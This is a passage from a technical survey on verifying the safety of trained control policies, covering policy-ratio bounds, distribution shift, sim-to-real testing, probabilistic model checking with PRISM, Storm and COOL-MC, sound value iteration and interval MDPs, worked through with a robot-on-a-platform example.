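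When all the candidates are tested on the same 300 scenarios, this correction is still valid but can be looser than necessary. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) instead computes bounds for all candidates together and accounts for the data they share. It keeps the existing policy unless a candidate's lower bound shows an improvement. *SNPL* (2025) first narrows the list of candidates and then applies corrected bounds. It also falls back on the existing policy.

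Dividing β among the candidates doesn't work for ordinary training, which searches a continuous range of network weights and so has no finite number of candidates. The alternative is to test only the chosen candidate, using fresh data. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and the other part to test its safety once. In the example, 300 fresh runs of the winner would show that it is unsafe about 99 times in 100.

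A team whose policy fails the test will usually retrain it and try again, and each attempt adds to the chance of a false certificate, even with new runs every time. One remedy is to allocate half of β, the allowed chance of a false certificate, to the first attempt, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds β. For a 1 percent bound on the failure probability at 95 percent confidence, the first attempt then needs 368 runs without a failure and the tenth needs 988. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) develops such validate-and-retry loops, and finds that tolerating a few failures in larger tests can greatly reduce the number of attempts.

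### SPoRt: limiting how far the policy moves

A fresh test requires someone to run the new policy before knowing whether it is safe. SPoRt, short for Safe Policy Ratio, avoids this by limiting how much the new policy can differ from one that has already been tested. Cloete and colleagues start with a base policy and a sampled bound $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ on its failure probability. They then require that, in every state, the new policy is at most α times as likely as the base policy to choose any given action. Over $T$ steps,

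$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

To see why, take one particular run. Its probability is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. The starting state and the environment contribute the same factors under both policies, so they cancel:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{run})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{run})} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \le \alpha^T.$$

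Each failing run becomes at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely, so the total probability of failure grows by at most the same factor. (With continuous actions, the probabilities of runs are densities and the total is an integral.) This bound doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities or which runs fail.

The confidence stays at 1 − β. If the base bound is true, the new bound is true for every policy that satisfies the ratio limit, including all the intermediate policies from training. A team can therefore pick any of these policies without dividing β among them.

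#### Enforcing the ratio

Cloete and colleagues use policies that draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ for each component of the action. Before each action, their program replaces the desired distribution with the closest one that meets the limit, a step called projection. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The limit is

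$$\prod_{i} \frac{\sigma_{\text{base},i}}{\sigma_i} \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_{\text{base},i})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{base},i}^2-\sigma_i^2)}\right) \le \alpha, \qquad \sigma_i < \sigma_{\text{base},i}.$$

The new distribution has to be narrower than the old one, because otherwise some extreme actions would become far more than α times as likely. The projection is a convex problem that a desktop computer solves in milliseconds. If the solver fails, the program can use the base policy for that step.

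With α = 1.12, the mean can move by no more than about 0.11 of the base policy's standard deviation. A base policy that explores widely therefore allows more change, and one that always picks the same action in a given state allows none.

During training, only the projected policy acts in the environment. The training algorithm, Projected PPO, is a version of PPO, a common method that improves a policy in small steps. Projected PPO measures those steps from the projected policy so that the network doesn't drift far from it.

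#### What the bound allowed in practice

The experiment used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small vehicle had to reach a circular goal within a time limit without first entering a circular hazard. To keep $T$ small, Cloete and colleagues let the policy act only a tenth as often as usual. They set the limit at 21 steps, while successful runs of the base policy took about 14. About 10,000 runs gave $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ = 0.009 with β = $10^{-7}$.

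They chose the limit of 21 by comparing horizons of up to 100 steps on those same runs. Dividing β by 100 would correct for this selection. By the binomial formula, the correction would raise $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ only to about 0.010, so omitting it does little harm here.

The new policy was meant to reach the goal faster. At α = 1.12, the guaranteed upper bound on its failure probability was near 0.1, and the average successful run had shortened from 14.0 steps to 13.7, or 2.1 percent. By α = 1.25, the bound was close to 1 and useless. But when Cloete and colleagues ran the new policies 1,000 times at each setting, the bounds from those tests stayed near 0.025 across this range.

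The true failure probability is probably below 0.025, because with β = $10^{-7}$, even 1,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 0.016, and three failures give about 0.025. Sample size also explains why the bound for the unchanged base policy is 0.009 from the original runs but 0.025 from the test. Up to about α = 1.05, the bound SPoRt computes in advance is at least as tight as the one from 1,000 new runs.

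The advance bound grows quickly because it allows every action to become α times as likely at every step. No policy could change in this way, because the probabilities of its actions must add up to 1. Making some actions more likely makes others less likely, and training a policy to reach the goal is unlikely to favour the actions that lead to a crash. The bound also counts all 21 steps for every run. A vehicle that hits the hazard on its seventh step has taken only seven actions, so at α = 1.12 that crash can become at most 2.2 times as likely, but the bound uses a factor of 10.8.

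In the tests with much larger α, the policies themselves could change a good deal. With α = 100, a policy trained with the projection needed 12.0 steps on average, and its test bound was still 0.025. A policy trained without regard to the hazard and projected only afterwards needed 11.3 steps, but it failed far more often, and its average path crossed the hazard. The advance bound is the same for both policies, so it could not have distinguished them.

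SPoRt is most useful for short tasks in which a first trial of the new policy would be dangerous. Over 1,000 steps, even α = 1.01 multiplies the bound by about 21,000. If a trial is acceptable, testing the new policy gives a better bound and doesn't limit how much the policy can change.

### A different environment

Cloete and colleagues extend the theorem to changes in the environment and the starting states, with a separate factor for each. Suppose the platform gets wet, and the robot's chance of falling from the edge doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. The theorem applies a factor of two to each of the four steps, so the failure bound grows 16 times, from 0.281 percent to 4.5 percent. The true probability is 0.56 percent, because the robot can fall only once, and only that last step became twice as likely. If the new environment allows something that never happened in the old one, no finite factor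 exists and the theorem gives no bound.

Other results use a distance between the distributions of runs before and after the change. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. Failure is an event, so if this distance is at most ρ, the failure probability rises by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a conformal guarantee with the same extra ρ.

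An additive penalty causes a large relative increase in the failure bound for policies that rarely fail. If ρ is 0.01, a bound of 0.1 percent becomes 1.1 percent. Other distances can give a smaller increase. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses f-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence. Computing a score from the runs cannot increase the divergence between their distributions, so a limit on that divergence also limits how much the failure rate can change. For example, with a KL divergence of at most 0.01, a failure bound of 0.30 percent rises to about 1.4 percent.

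Both kinds of distance can be very large for a harmless change, such as a real robot that always stops a millimetre to the left of the simulated one. Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move the runs of one distribution to turn it into the other. If this average is 1 millimetre, at most 1 percent of runs move by 10 centimetres or more. The real failure probability is then at most 1 percent plus the fraction of simulated runs that failed or came within 10 centimetres of failing. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) uses this distance to plan energy storage in parked electric cars. It also notes that a provable guarantee is extremely difficult to obtain without any connection between the old and new distributions.

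*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys these methods and their variants. All of them take the distance as given, so somebody has to justify it with evidence other than the original runs, which contain no information about the new environment.

A bound can fail soon after conditions leave the tested range. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a 5 percent limit on violations by robot policies that turn images and written instructions into movements. The median violation rate stayed below the limit for a subset of the objects and for a different group of tasks. When the noise level σ exceeded the calibrated range, the rate rose to 5.4 percent at σ = 0.21 and 11.2 percent at σ = 0.30. The recommended precaution is to calibrate on a slightly wider range than the robot is expected to meet.

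### From simulator to hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained and verified policies in simulation and then ran them on two machines, a cart that balances a pole and a four-rotor drone. They built on the train-and-verify loop of *SMC-ES* (2026), which trains a policy on a set of scenarios, tests it on new ones, adds any failures to the training set and repeats. The test restarts from scratch after every change to the policy. When a policy passes, the method enlarges the region of starting states and continues. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies the same procedure to very small networks.

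Each scenario started from a state drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid. In one of the two versions of the method, the scenarios also included random errors in the sensor readings (5 percent) and in the actions (1 percent of the physical limits). The resulting certificate means that, with 99 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of such scenarios break a safety constraint or fall short of a stated level of reward. This confidence applies to a single verification, not to the whole loop of repeated attempts.

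The final regions were larger than those that could be guaranteed mathematically for a linear controller, by a factor of 6.14 for the cart and 224 for the drone. Because the drone's state has twelve dimensions and the cart's has four, both figures correspond to stretching each axis by about 57 percent on average. Four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning methods all failed the verification, with failure rates from 2.6 to 54 percent, and Curcio and colleagues did not try them on the machines.

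On the real cart, the policy trained with noise brought the system to rest within 58 to 85 control steps, or less than two seconds. The policy trained without noise took 699 to 941 steps. With a powerful fan on, the noise-trained policy needed 62 to 86 steps, while the other needed at least 910. On the drone, the noise-trained policy also followed its route most accurately, with and without the fan. The linear controller failed on the drone when the fan was on, although it had been proved safe for its simplified model.

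Policies from the first stage of training had passed the same kind of verification on the smaller region. But the one trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart, and neither first-stage drone policy completed its route in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware. The results are consistent with that, but noise in training also mattered, since the first-stage policy trained with noise did stabilise the cart. The hardware results are times and tracking errors, which don't bound the failure probability of either machine.

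#### Measuring the gap

Some researchers measure how much the simulator's predictions differ from the machine's behavior and include the difference in the simulation. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) sent random commands to small wheeled robots and recorded how much each movement differed from the prediction of a simple model. The largest error in 600 observations was 0.198. The zero-failure formula then gives 95 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of such errors are no larger than this. They then added random disturbances of up to this size to the model and looked for a controller that succeeded in at least 99 percent of simulated runs.

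The chosen controller succeeded in all 40 hardware runs, and a four-legged robot put through the same procedure succeeded in all ten. These results alone show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rates are at most about 7 and 26 percent. The simulation provides further evidence, but its 99 percent figure doesn't carry over to the machine, because the limit on the error applies to one step at a time. If each step independently had a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding that limit, about 63 percent of 200-step runs would exceed it at least once. Real errors may also push consistently in one direction, while the simulated disturbances are random and partly cancel out. In their abstract, Akella and colleagues claim an arbitrarily high probability of safe behaviour on the hardware, which their theorems don't establish. In the body of the paper, they say more cautiously that a controller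 that does well in the widened model should be likely to do well on the machine.

They also tried at least ten sets of controllers before one passed, and did not correct for the repeated attempts. In this case, a further check with 20,000 simulated scenarios supported the result.

A model of the gap can leave out something important. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller designed for a simulator without randomness 1,000 times in one with random noise, and it collided 44 times. After they included the noise in their estimate of the gap, a redesigned controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state. Their theorem gives a 95.95 percent guarantee only for the average path in the simulator, and individual runs can hit an obstacle that the average path avoids. For individual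 simulator runs from that starting state, counting the 1,000 clean runs gives a more useful bound of at most 0.30 percent collisions at 95 percent confidence.

#### Pairing simulated and real runs

A valid bound for the machine requires runs on the machine, but simulation can reduce the number needed. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) recreate each real trial in the simulator and use the pairs to correct the estimate from a much larger set of simulated trials. Suppose the policy fails in 3 percent of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it fails six times in reality and four times in simulation. The real failure rate in the pairs is two percentage points higher than the simulated rate, so the corrected estimate is 5 percent. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however poor the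 simulator is, provided the real trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest.

In their experiments with robot arms, this saved 20 to 25 percent of the hardware trials. With a poor enough simulator, it saved none. The savings are also limited when failures are rare, because only the paired trials can reveal failures that the simulator misses. If the simulated and real outcomes agree in all 100 pairs, the machine could still fail in up to 3 percent of the cases that look safe in simulation, at 95 percent confidence. Reducing that figure to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 real runs, as many as would be needed without a simulator.

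## Exact model checking of a policy on a finite model

The robot's 1,000 test runs gave only an upper bound of 0.77 percent on its failure probability. Someone who has the robot's transition table can calculate that probability exactly, without test runs or a confidence level. Probabilistic model checkers do this for models with thousands or millions of states, and for requirements more complicated than "do not fall".

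*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised programs were correct. The main general-purpose tools today are PRISM (developed by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker), Storm and the Modest toolset.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

An engineer first writes the environment as an MDP, including actions that the policy may never choose. Suppose the robot on the platform has two actions in each place:

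| Place | Action | To centre | To edge | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | work | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Centre | wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge | step back | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Edge | turn | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

In PRISM's modelling language, which Storm also reads, the first row becomes

`[work] s=2 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);`

The command applies when the robot is in state 2, the centre. "Work" leaves it there with probability 0.9 and moves it to state 1, the edge, with probability 0.1.

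COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, then builds the induced Markov chain. Starting from the initial state, it queries the policy for an action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear. The robot's policy chooses "work" at the centre and "step back" at the edge, so two queries are enough to build the three-state chain from the first section.

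COOL-MC only records what the network does in each state that the closed loop can reach, so the network's behaviour on other inputs can't affect the result. Gross and Spieker (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the method works for a network of any size because it doesn't examine the weights, unlike methods that encode the network in the verification problem. A larger network only makes each query slower.

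The method requires finitely many states and actions, and a policy whose choice of action depends only on the current state. If the choice also depends on the previous action, the engineer has to include that action in the state, which can multiply the number of states by the number of actions.

A policy may also choose its actions at random. The induced chain then weights each action by the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the policy chooses it:

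$$P^{\pi}(s, s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

If the robot at the edge steps back with probability 0.9 and turns with probability 0.1, its chance of falling from there is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014. Its failure probability over four steps is 0.393 percent. An earlier version of COOL-MC, which kept only the most likely action in each state, would have given 0.281 percent.

Gross and Spieker found a far larger difference in a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action, and 1 when it chose actions randomly, as it was trained to do. Over an unbounded horizon, even a rarely chosen bad action can make a collision certain if the policy keeps returning to situations where it might choose that action. Engineers therefore need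 to check the version of the policy they will deploy.

### Stating the property in PCTL

Model checkers need the requirement in a formal language, usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL property puts a limit on the probability of a set of runs. For example, $P_{\le 0.003}(\Diamond^{\le 4}\, \text{fallen})$ means that the probability of a fall within four steps is at most 0.3 percent. The diamond stands for "eventually", and without the "≤ 4" it would cover an unbounded horizon. Most tools also accept queries that ask for a number instead of a yes or no:

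| Query | Meaning | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| $P_{=?}(\Diamond^{\le 4}\, \text{fallen})$ | Probability of a fall within four steps | 0.2809% |
| $P_{=?}(\Diamond\, \text{fallen})$ | Probability of ever falling | 100% |
| $T_{=?}(\Diamond\, \text{fallen})$ | Average number of steps before the fall | 1,100 |

The "until" operator, written U, expresses reach-avoid properties. Suppose the robot now has a task. At each step from the centre, it finishes the task and switches off with probability 0.01, and its probability of staying at the centre falls from 0.9 to 0.89. The property $P_{\ge 0.9}(\neg\text{fallen}\; U\; \text{finished})$ requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot finishes without falling first. The robot meets this requirement, with a probability of 10/11, or about 90.9 percent.

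### Solving for the failure probability

The original robot, which has no task, can fall only from the edge. It is there with probability 0.1 after one step, 0.09 after two and 0.0909 after three. The probability of a fall within four steps is therefore

$$0.01 \times (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.0909) = 0.002809.$$

An unbounded horizon has no last step, so the calculation uses equations instead. Let $x_s$ be the probability of ever falling from state $s$. This must equal the average of the probabilities in the possible next states:

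$$x_0 = 1, \qquad x_1 = 0.99\,x_2 + 0.01\,x_0, \qquad x_2 = 0.9\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_1.$$

The last equation gives $x_2 = x_1$, and the one before it then gives $x_1 = 1$, so the robot is certain to fall eventually. Similar equations give $h_s$, the average number of steps from state $s$ until the fall. Solving $h_2 = 1 + 0.9h_2 + 0.1h_1$ and $h_1 = 1 + 0.99h_2$ gives $h_2$ = 1,100. For the robot with a task, the equation for the centre becomes $x_2 = 0.89x_2 + 0.1x_1$, and the probability of ever falling drops to 1/11, or about 9.09 percent.

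A chain with a million states has a million such equations. Before solving them, the model checker searches the chain for states from which failure is impossible and sets their failure probability to zero. Without this step, the equations can have more than one solution. For example, if the robot waits at the centre forever, the equation for that state is $x_2 = x_2$, which any number satisfies.

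The same approach gives the best result that any policy could achieve. The model checker works on the whole MDP and, in each state, takes the action with the lowest failure probability:

$$x_s = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{s'}.$$

For the robot without a task, the minimum is zero because waiting at the centre is safe. This comparison is useful only if the property also requires the robot to achieve something.

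#### Value iteration

Solving a large system of equations directly can take too long, so PRISM and Storm by default use value iteration, which repeats a simple averaging step. It starts with the value 1 for the failed state and 0 for every other state. In each round, it replaces every state's value with the average over its possible next states. For the original robot, this gives:

| Round | Centre | Edge |
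|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.01099 |
| 4 | 0.002809 | 0.011881 |

After $k$ rounds, each value is the probability of failing within $k$ steps from that state. The calculation covers every starting state at once, so a robot that starts at the edge doesn't need separate tests. Checking a property bounded by $T$ steps takes exactly $T$ rounds. For a chain with 42,000 transitions and a horizon of 200 steps, this takes about 8.4 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

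### When "exact" is only approximate

For an unbounded horizon, value iteration approaches the answer from below and may never reach it. Programs traditionally stop when the values change by less than some tolerance in one round. But the values can be rising that slowly while still far below the answer.

For the robot with a task, value iteration with a tolerance of 0.0001 stops after 222 rounds and gives an 8.1 percent probability of ever falling, while the correct value is 9.09 percent. The error is about a hundred times the tolerance. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports the same fault in PRISM and Storm. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both programs returned 0.7248 on a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75. Underestimating a failure probability in this way makes the system look safer than it is.

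According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a valid stopping rule for value iteration until a few years earlier, and all model checkers relied on unproved ones. This probably did limited harm, since ordinary value iteration is accurate enough on most models researchers have tried (*Optimistic Value Iteration*, 2019). But someone who needs a safety guarantee can't tell from the output whether their model is an exception.

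#### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration corrects the stopping rule by running a second sequence that starts at 1 in every undecided state and approaches the answer from above. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration took about 300,000 rounds.

Their own method, sound value iteration, usually needs fewer. It divides runs into those that fail within $k$ steps and those that are still undecided after $k$ steps. Let $v_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$, and $r_k(s)$ the probability of still being undecided. If $s$ is the undecided state with the highest probability $x$ of ever failing, then $x$ can be at most $v_k(s) + r_k(s)\,x$, because no undecided run can end up anywhere worse. Rearranging gives

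$$x \le \frac{v_k(s)}{1 - r_k(s)}.$$

The worst state is unknown, so the program takes the largest value of this fraction over all undecided states as an upper bound. The smallest value gives a lower bound.

For the robot with a task, 36.6 percent of runs are still undecided after 100 rounds. Interval iteration allows for anywhere from none to all of these runs ending in a fall, so it bounds the overall probability of a fall between 5.7 and 42.3 percent. Sound value iteration bounds the share of undecided runs that end in a fall between 9.0 and 10.5 percent, which narrows the overall range to 9.04 to 9.57 percent. On a large set of benchmarks, Quatmann and Katoen found that sound value iteration was about 20 percent faster on average.

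#### Rounding and certificates

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually keep only about 16 significant digits. Numbers such as 0.1 and 0.99 have no exact binary form, so almost every calculation involves a tiny error. The error makes no practical difference to the robot's four-step result, but it can matter for very small probabilities. For example, if a program calculates the probability of a safe run and subtracts it from 1, a failure probability below about $10^{-16}$ can come out as zero.

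One remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Another is to calculate with fractions, which is exact but slow because the numbers can get very long. For example, the exact probability that the original robot falls within 200 steps has 300 decimal places.

A third is to produce a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. For the robot with a task, somebody claims that the probability of ever falling is at most 0.10 from the centre and 0.11 from the edge. One round of value iteration, starting from these numbers, gives

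$$0.89 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.10, \qquad 0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.109.$$

Neither result exceeds the claimed value. This proves the claim, because ordinary value iteration starts at zero, below the claimed values, and the check shows that no round can take it above them. The check takes one round and is easy to do with fractions, however the claimed values were found. Optimistic value iteration looks for such values by running ordinary value iteration, raising the results slightly and checking them. If the check fails, it continues iterating and tries again.

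Even a sound method needs a tolerance small enough for the probability being verified. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives Storm's default tolerance as $10^{-6}$. If that is an absolute error, it is far too coarse to verify a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over an unbounded time horizon.

### Results for trained policies

Gross and Spieker trained policies with PPO on three small tasks and checked the policies' random behaviour. Two of the tasks were Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and Avoidance, in which an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid.

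| Task | States | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 496 | Crosses safely with probability 0.7 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber | 40,960 | Collides eventually with probability 1 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance | 15,625 | Collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84 | 1,325 s |

Building the chain took nearly all of this time. Without a policy to query, Storm built and checked the whole Crazy Climber MDP, which has the same number of states, in 0.4 seconds. Checking the MDP doesn't show how the trained policy behaves, but it can show how much the policy could improve. In Freeway, the best possible policy always crosses safely, so the trained policy's 30 percent failure rate is due to the policy rather than the traffic.

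#### Language models as policies

Queries are much slower when the policy is a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each state to the language model in words and read the action from its reply. They fixed the random seeds so that the same description always produced the same reply. One task was Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with four holes. With a small reasoning model as the policy, a chain of 17 states took 15,276 seconds, or about 15 minutes per state.

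Another language model, Mistral, never fell into a hole, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning fell in with probability 0.18. But Mistral was safe because it never got near the goal. Its chain had only four states, and the shortest path to the goal passes through seven squares.

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small policy networks directly, without any training. Gross then checked the networks with COOL-MC on Frozen Lake, a taxi task with 8,560 states and a stock-trading task with 14,551. In all 18 runs, the network achieved the highest probability of success that any policy could. On Frozen Lake this is only 0.822, because the ice is so slippery that even an optimal policy sometimes falls into a hole.

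The experiment also shows that a policy's accuracy on individual decisions can be a poor measure of its safety. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39 percent of states, yet completed both of their jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes didn't affect the outcome. Gross then added a safety requirement that the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel until both jobs are done. One network met this requirement with probability 1. After a round of corrections, it chose optimal actions in 98.4 percent of states instead of 37.9, but met the requirement with probability 0. The model checker found the failure, and the language model repaired the network using the checker's feedback.

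A perfect result on one property may not extend to a slightly different one. When Gross gave the six original taxi networks a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The first check had ended after two jobs, so it never reached the states in which these two networks fail.

#### Ordering platelets for a blood bank

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy for ordering platelets, a blood product that expires within about five days. Under this policy, the probability of running out of stock within 200 steps is 2.9 percent. The model uses two steps per day, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps cover 100 days.

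An "until" query gave a 1.5 percent probability that stock runs out without first falling to between one and four units. About half of all stockouts therefore come without a low-stock warning that would give staff time to react.

The best possible policy has a stockout probability of about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly a hundred million times lower. Sampling could have put a good bound on the 2.9 percent, but it couldn't have shown that almost all of this risk was avoidable.

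Both figures depend on what the model counts as a stockout. The day's demand and the next morning's delivery happen in the same step, and the stock is "empty" only if nothing remains after both. If demand exceeds the stock on a day when an order is on its way, some patients go without platelets but the model records no stockout. The model also leaves out any demand above 20 units a day. On the busiest day of the week, when demand averages eight units, the omitted outcomes have a total probability of about one in 10,000, which is small compared with 2.9 percent but much larger than 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰.

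### State explosion

The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of variables, a problem called state explosion. The platelet model has the following variables:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Day of the week | 7 |
| Stock in each of five age groups | 31 each |
| Order on its way | 31 |
| Step within the day | 2 |

Multiplying these gives

$$7 \times 31^5 \times 31 \times 2 = 7 \times 31^6 \times 2 \approx 12.4 \text{ billion}$$

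combinations. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 99 gigabytes. A sixth age group would multiply the total by another 31.

Most of these combinations can't occur, partly because the blood bank has room for only 30 units in total. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, and the trained policy reaches only 5,209 of them. This reduction is the main advantage of building the chain from the policy's choices. The reduction may be small for a policy that explores widely, and there was none in Crazy Climber. Computing the best achievable probability still requires the full MDP. That was possible for the platelet model, and the model of sepsis treatment in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) is also small enough for PRISM or Storm to check in full.

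Model checkers can compress large models. Volk and colleagues demonstrate two methods on a children's board game with 22,469 states. Decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once, represent its 44,954 transitions with 946 nodes. Bisimulation removes 95 percent of the states by merging those that behave identically. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that decision diagrams made it possible to analyse models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states. Such models are unusually regular, however, and even with compression, COOL-MC must query the policy in every reachable state.

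Physical machines are also difficult to check because their positions and speeds vary continuously. An engineer can round each variable to one of ten values. The cart and pole from the previous section, with four variables, then has at most 10,000 states, and the drone, with twelve, has up to a trillion. At the speed of the Crazy Climber experiment, about 32 milliseconds per state, building the chain would take about five minutes for the cart and a thousand years for the drone. The result would also apply only to the rounded model, as with the rounded aircraft system in the first section.

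### An exact answer from a wrong model

On the wet platform from the previous section, the robot's real failure probability is 0.56 percent. A model checker that still uses the old table computes 0.2809 percent, and neither a tighter tolerance nor a certificate would reveal the mistake.

Small errors in a model can have large effects over a long run. In the board game that Volk and colleagues analyse, players try to collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. They then used an interval model, which replaces each probability with a range, to let the probability of each face vary by up to 1/36 from 1/6. The best winning probability could then be anywhere from 0.4315 to 0.7961. This uncertainty about the die mattered much more than the players' choices.

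The policy can also differ from its model. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) checked policies that run on quantum computers, where hardware noise affects the choice of action. Gross calls the model exact if the policy was trained in a simulator under the same noise, but only an idealised approximation if it was trained on real hardware, whose noise is not fully known.

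The result therefore shows that, in the model defined by this transition table, the original robot has a 0.2809 percent probability of falling within four steps if it starts at the centre and follows the policy.

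## Abstractions that bracket the failure probability

The robot's transition table treats "near an edge" as one state with a 0.01 chance of falling. On a real platform, this state would be a strip of floor with infinitely many positions, and the chance of falling would depend on the robot's distance from the drop. Suppose it rises from 0.005 at the inner side of the strip to 0.02 at the outer side. A model checker cannot list every position, but it can keep the three states, assign this range to the transition from the edge to the ground, and compute the failure probability once with 0.02 and once with 0.005. The true probability lies between the two results.

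A smaller model of this kind is an abstraction. Each of its states represents a group of original states, and its designer has to make sure that the results of checking it also hold for the original system.

### Ranges instead of probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. Any probabilities within these limits are possible, as long as those for the next states add up to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the analysis as a game in which the policy chooses the actions and an opponent, "nature", chooses the probabilities. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability if nature tries to make the robot fall, and a lower bound if nature tries to keep it on the platform.

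With $q$ for the chance of falling from the edge in one step, the robot falls within four steps with probability

$$q\,(0.281 - 0.01q).$$

The failure probability increases with $q$ throughout the range, so $q$ = 0.005 gives a lower bound of 0.14 percent and $q$ = 0.02 gives an upper bound of 0.56 percent. For the robot with a task, the probability of ever falling is between 4.8 and 16.7 percent.

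In larger models, nature's best choice can change from one round of value iteration to the next, so each round has to find it again:

$$u_s = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, u_{s'}.$$

Here $u_s$ is the upper bound for state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}(s)$ contains all the probabilities that the limits allow there. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower bound.

The maximum is easy to find. The program gives every next state its lower limit, then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the state that has the highest failure probability. Suppose the robot can also stay near the edge for another step:

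| Next state | Allowed range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Edge | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| Centre | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The lower limits add up to 0.915, which leaves 0.085 of probability to assign. In the worst case, 0.015 of this goes to "fallen", 0.07 to "edge" and none to "centre".

Nature may choose different probabilities on every visit to a state. This suits the strip of floor, because the robot can be in a different position each time. It is less suitable when one unknown fact, such as the friction of the floor, affects many transitions. An interval MDP still allows the floor to be slippery at one edge and dry at another, which makes the bracket wider than necessary. However, intervals keep the calculation fast. Suilen and colleagues explain that models with dependencies between transitions are NP-hard to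 solve in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them quickly.

The ranges can come from grouping states, from an engineer's doubts about a model, or from sampled data, as in *DARSY* (2026).

### Finding the range for a region

For a continuous system, the designer divides the state space into regions and needs lower and upper limits on the probability of each possible step from one region to another. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) uses a general method that divides the random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, into cells with known probabilities. For each cell, the method computes the set of all states the system could reach in one step from anywhere in the starting region. The cell's probability counts towards both limits if this set lies entirely inside the target region, and towards the upper limit alone if the set only partly overlaps it.

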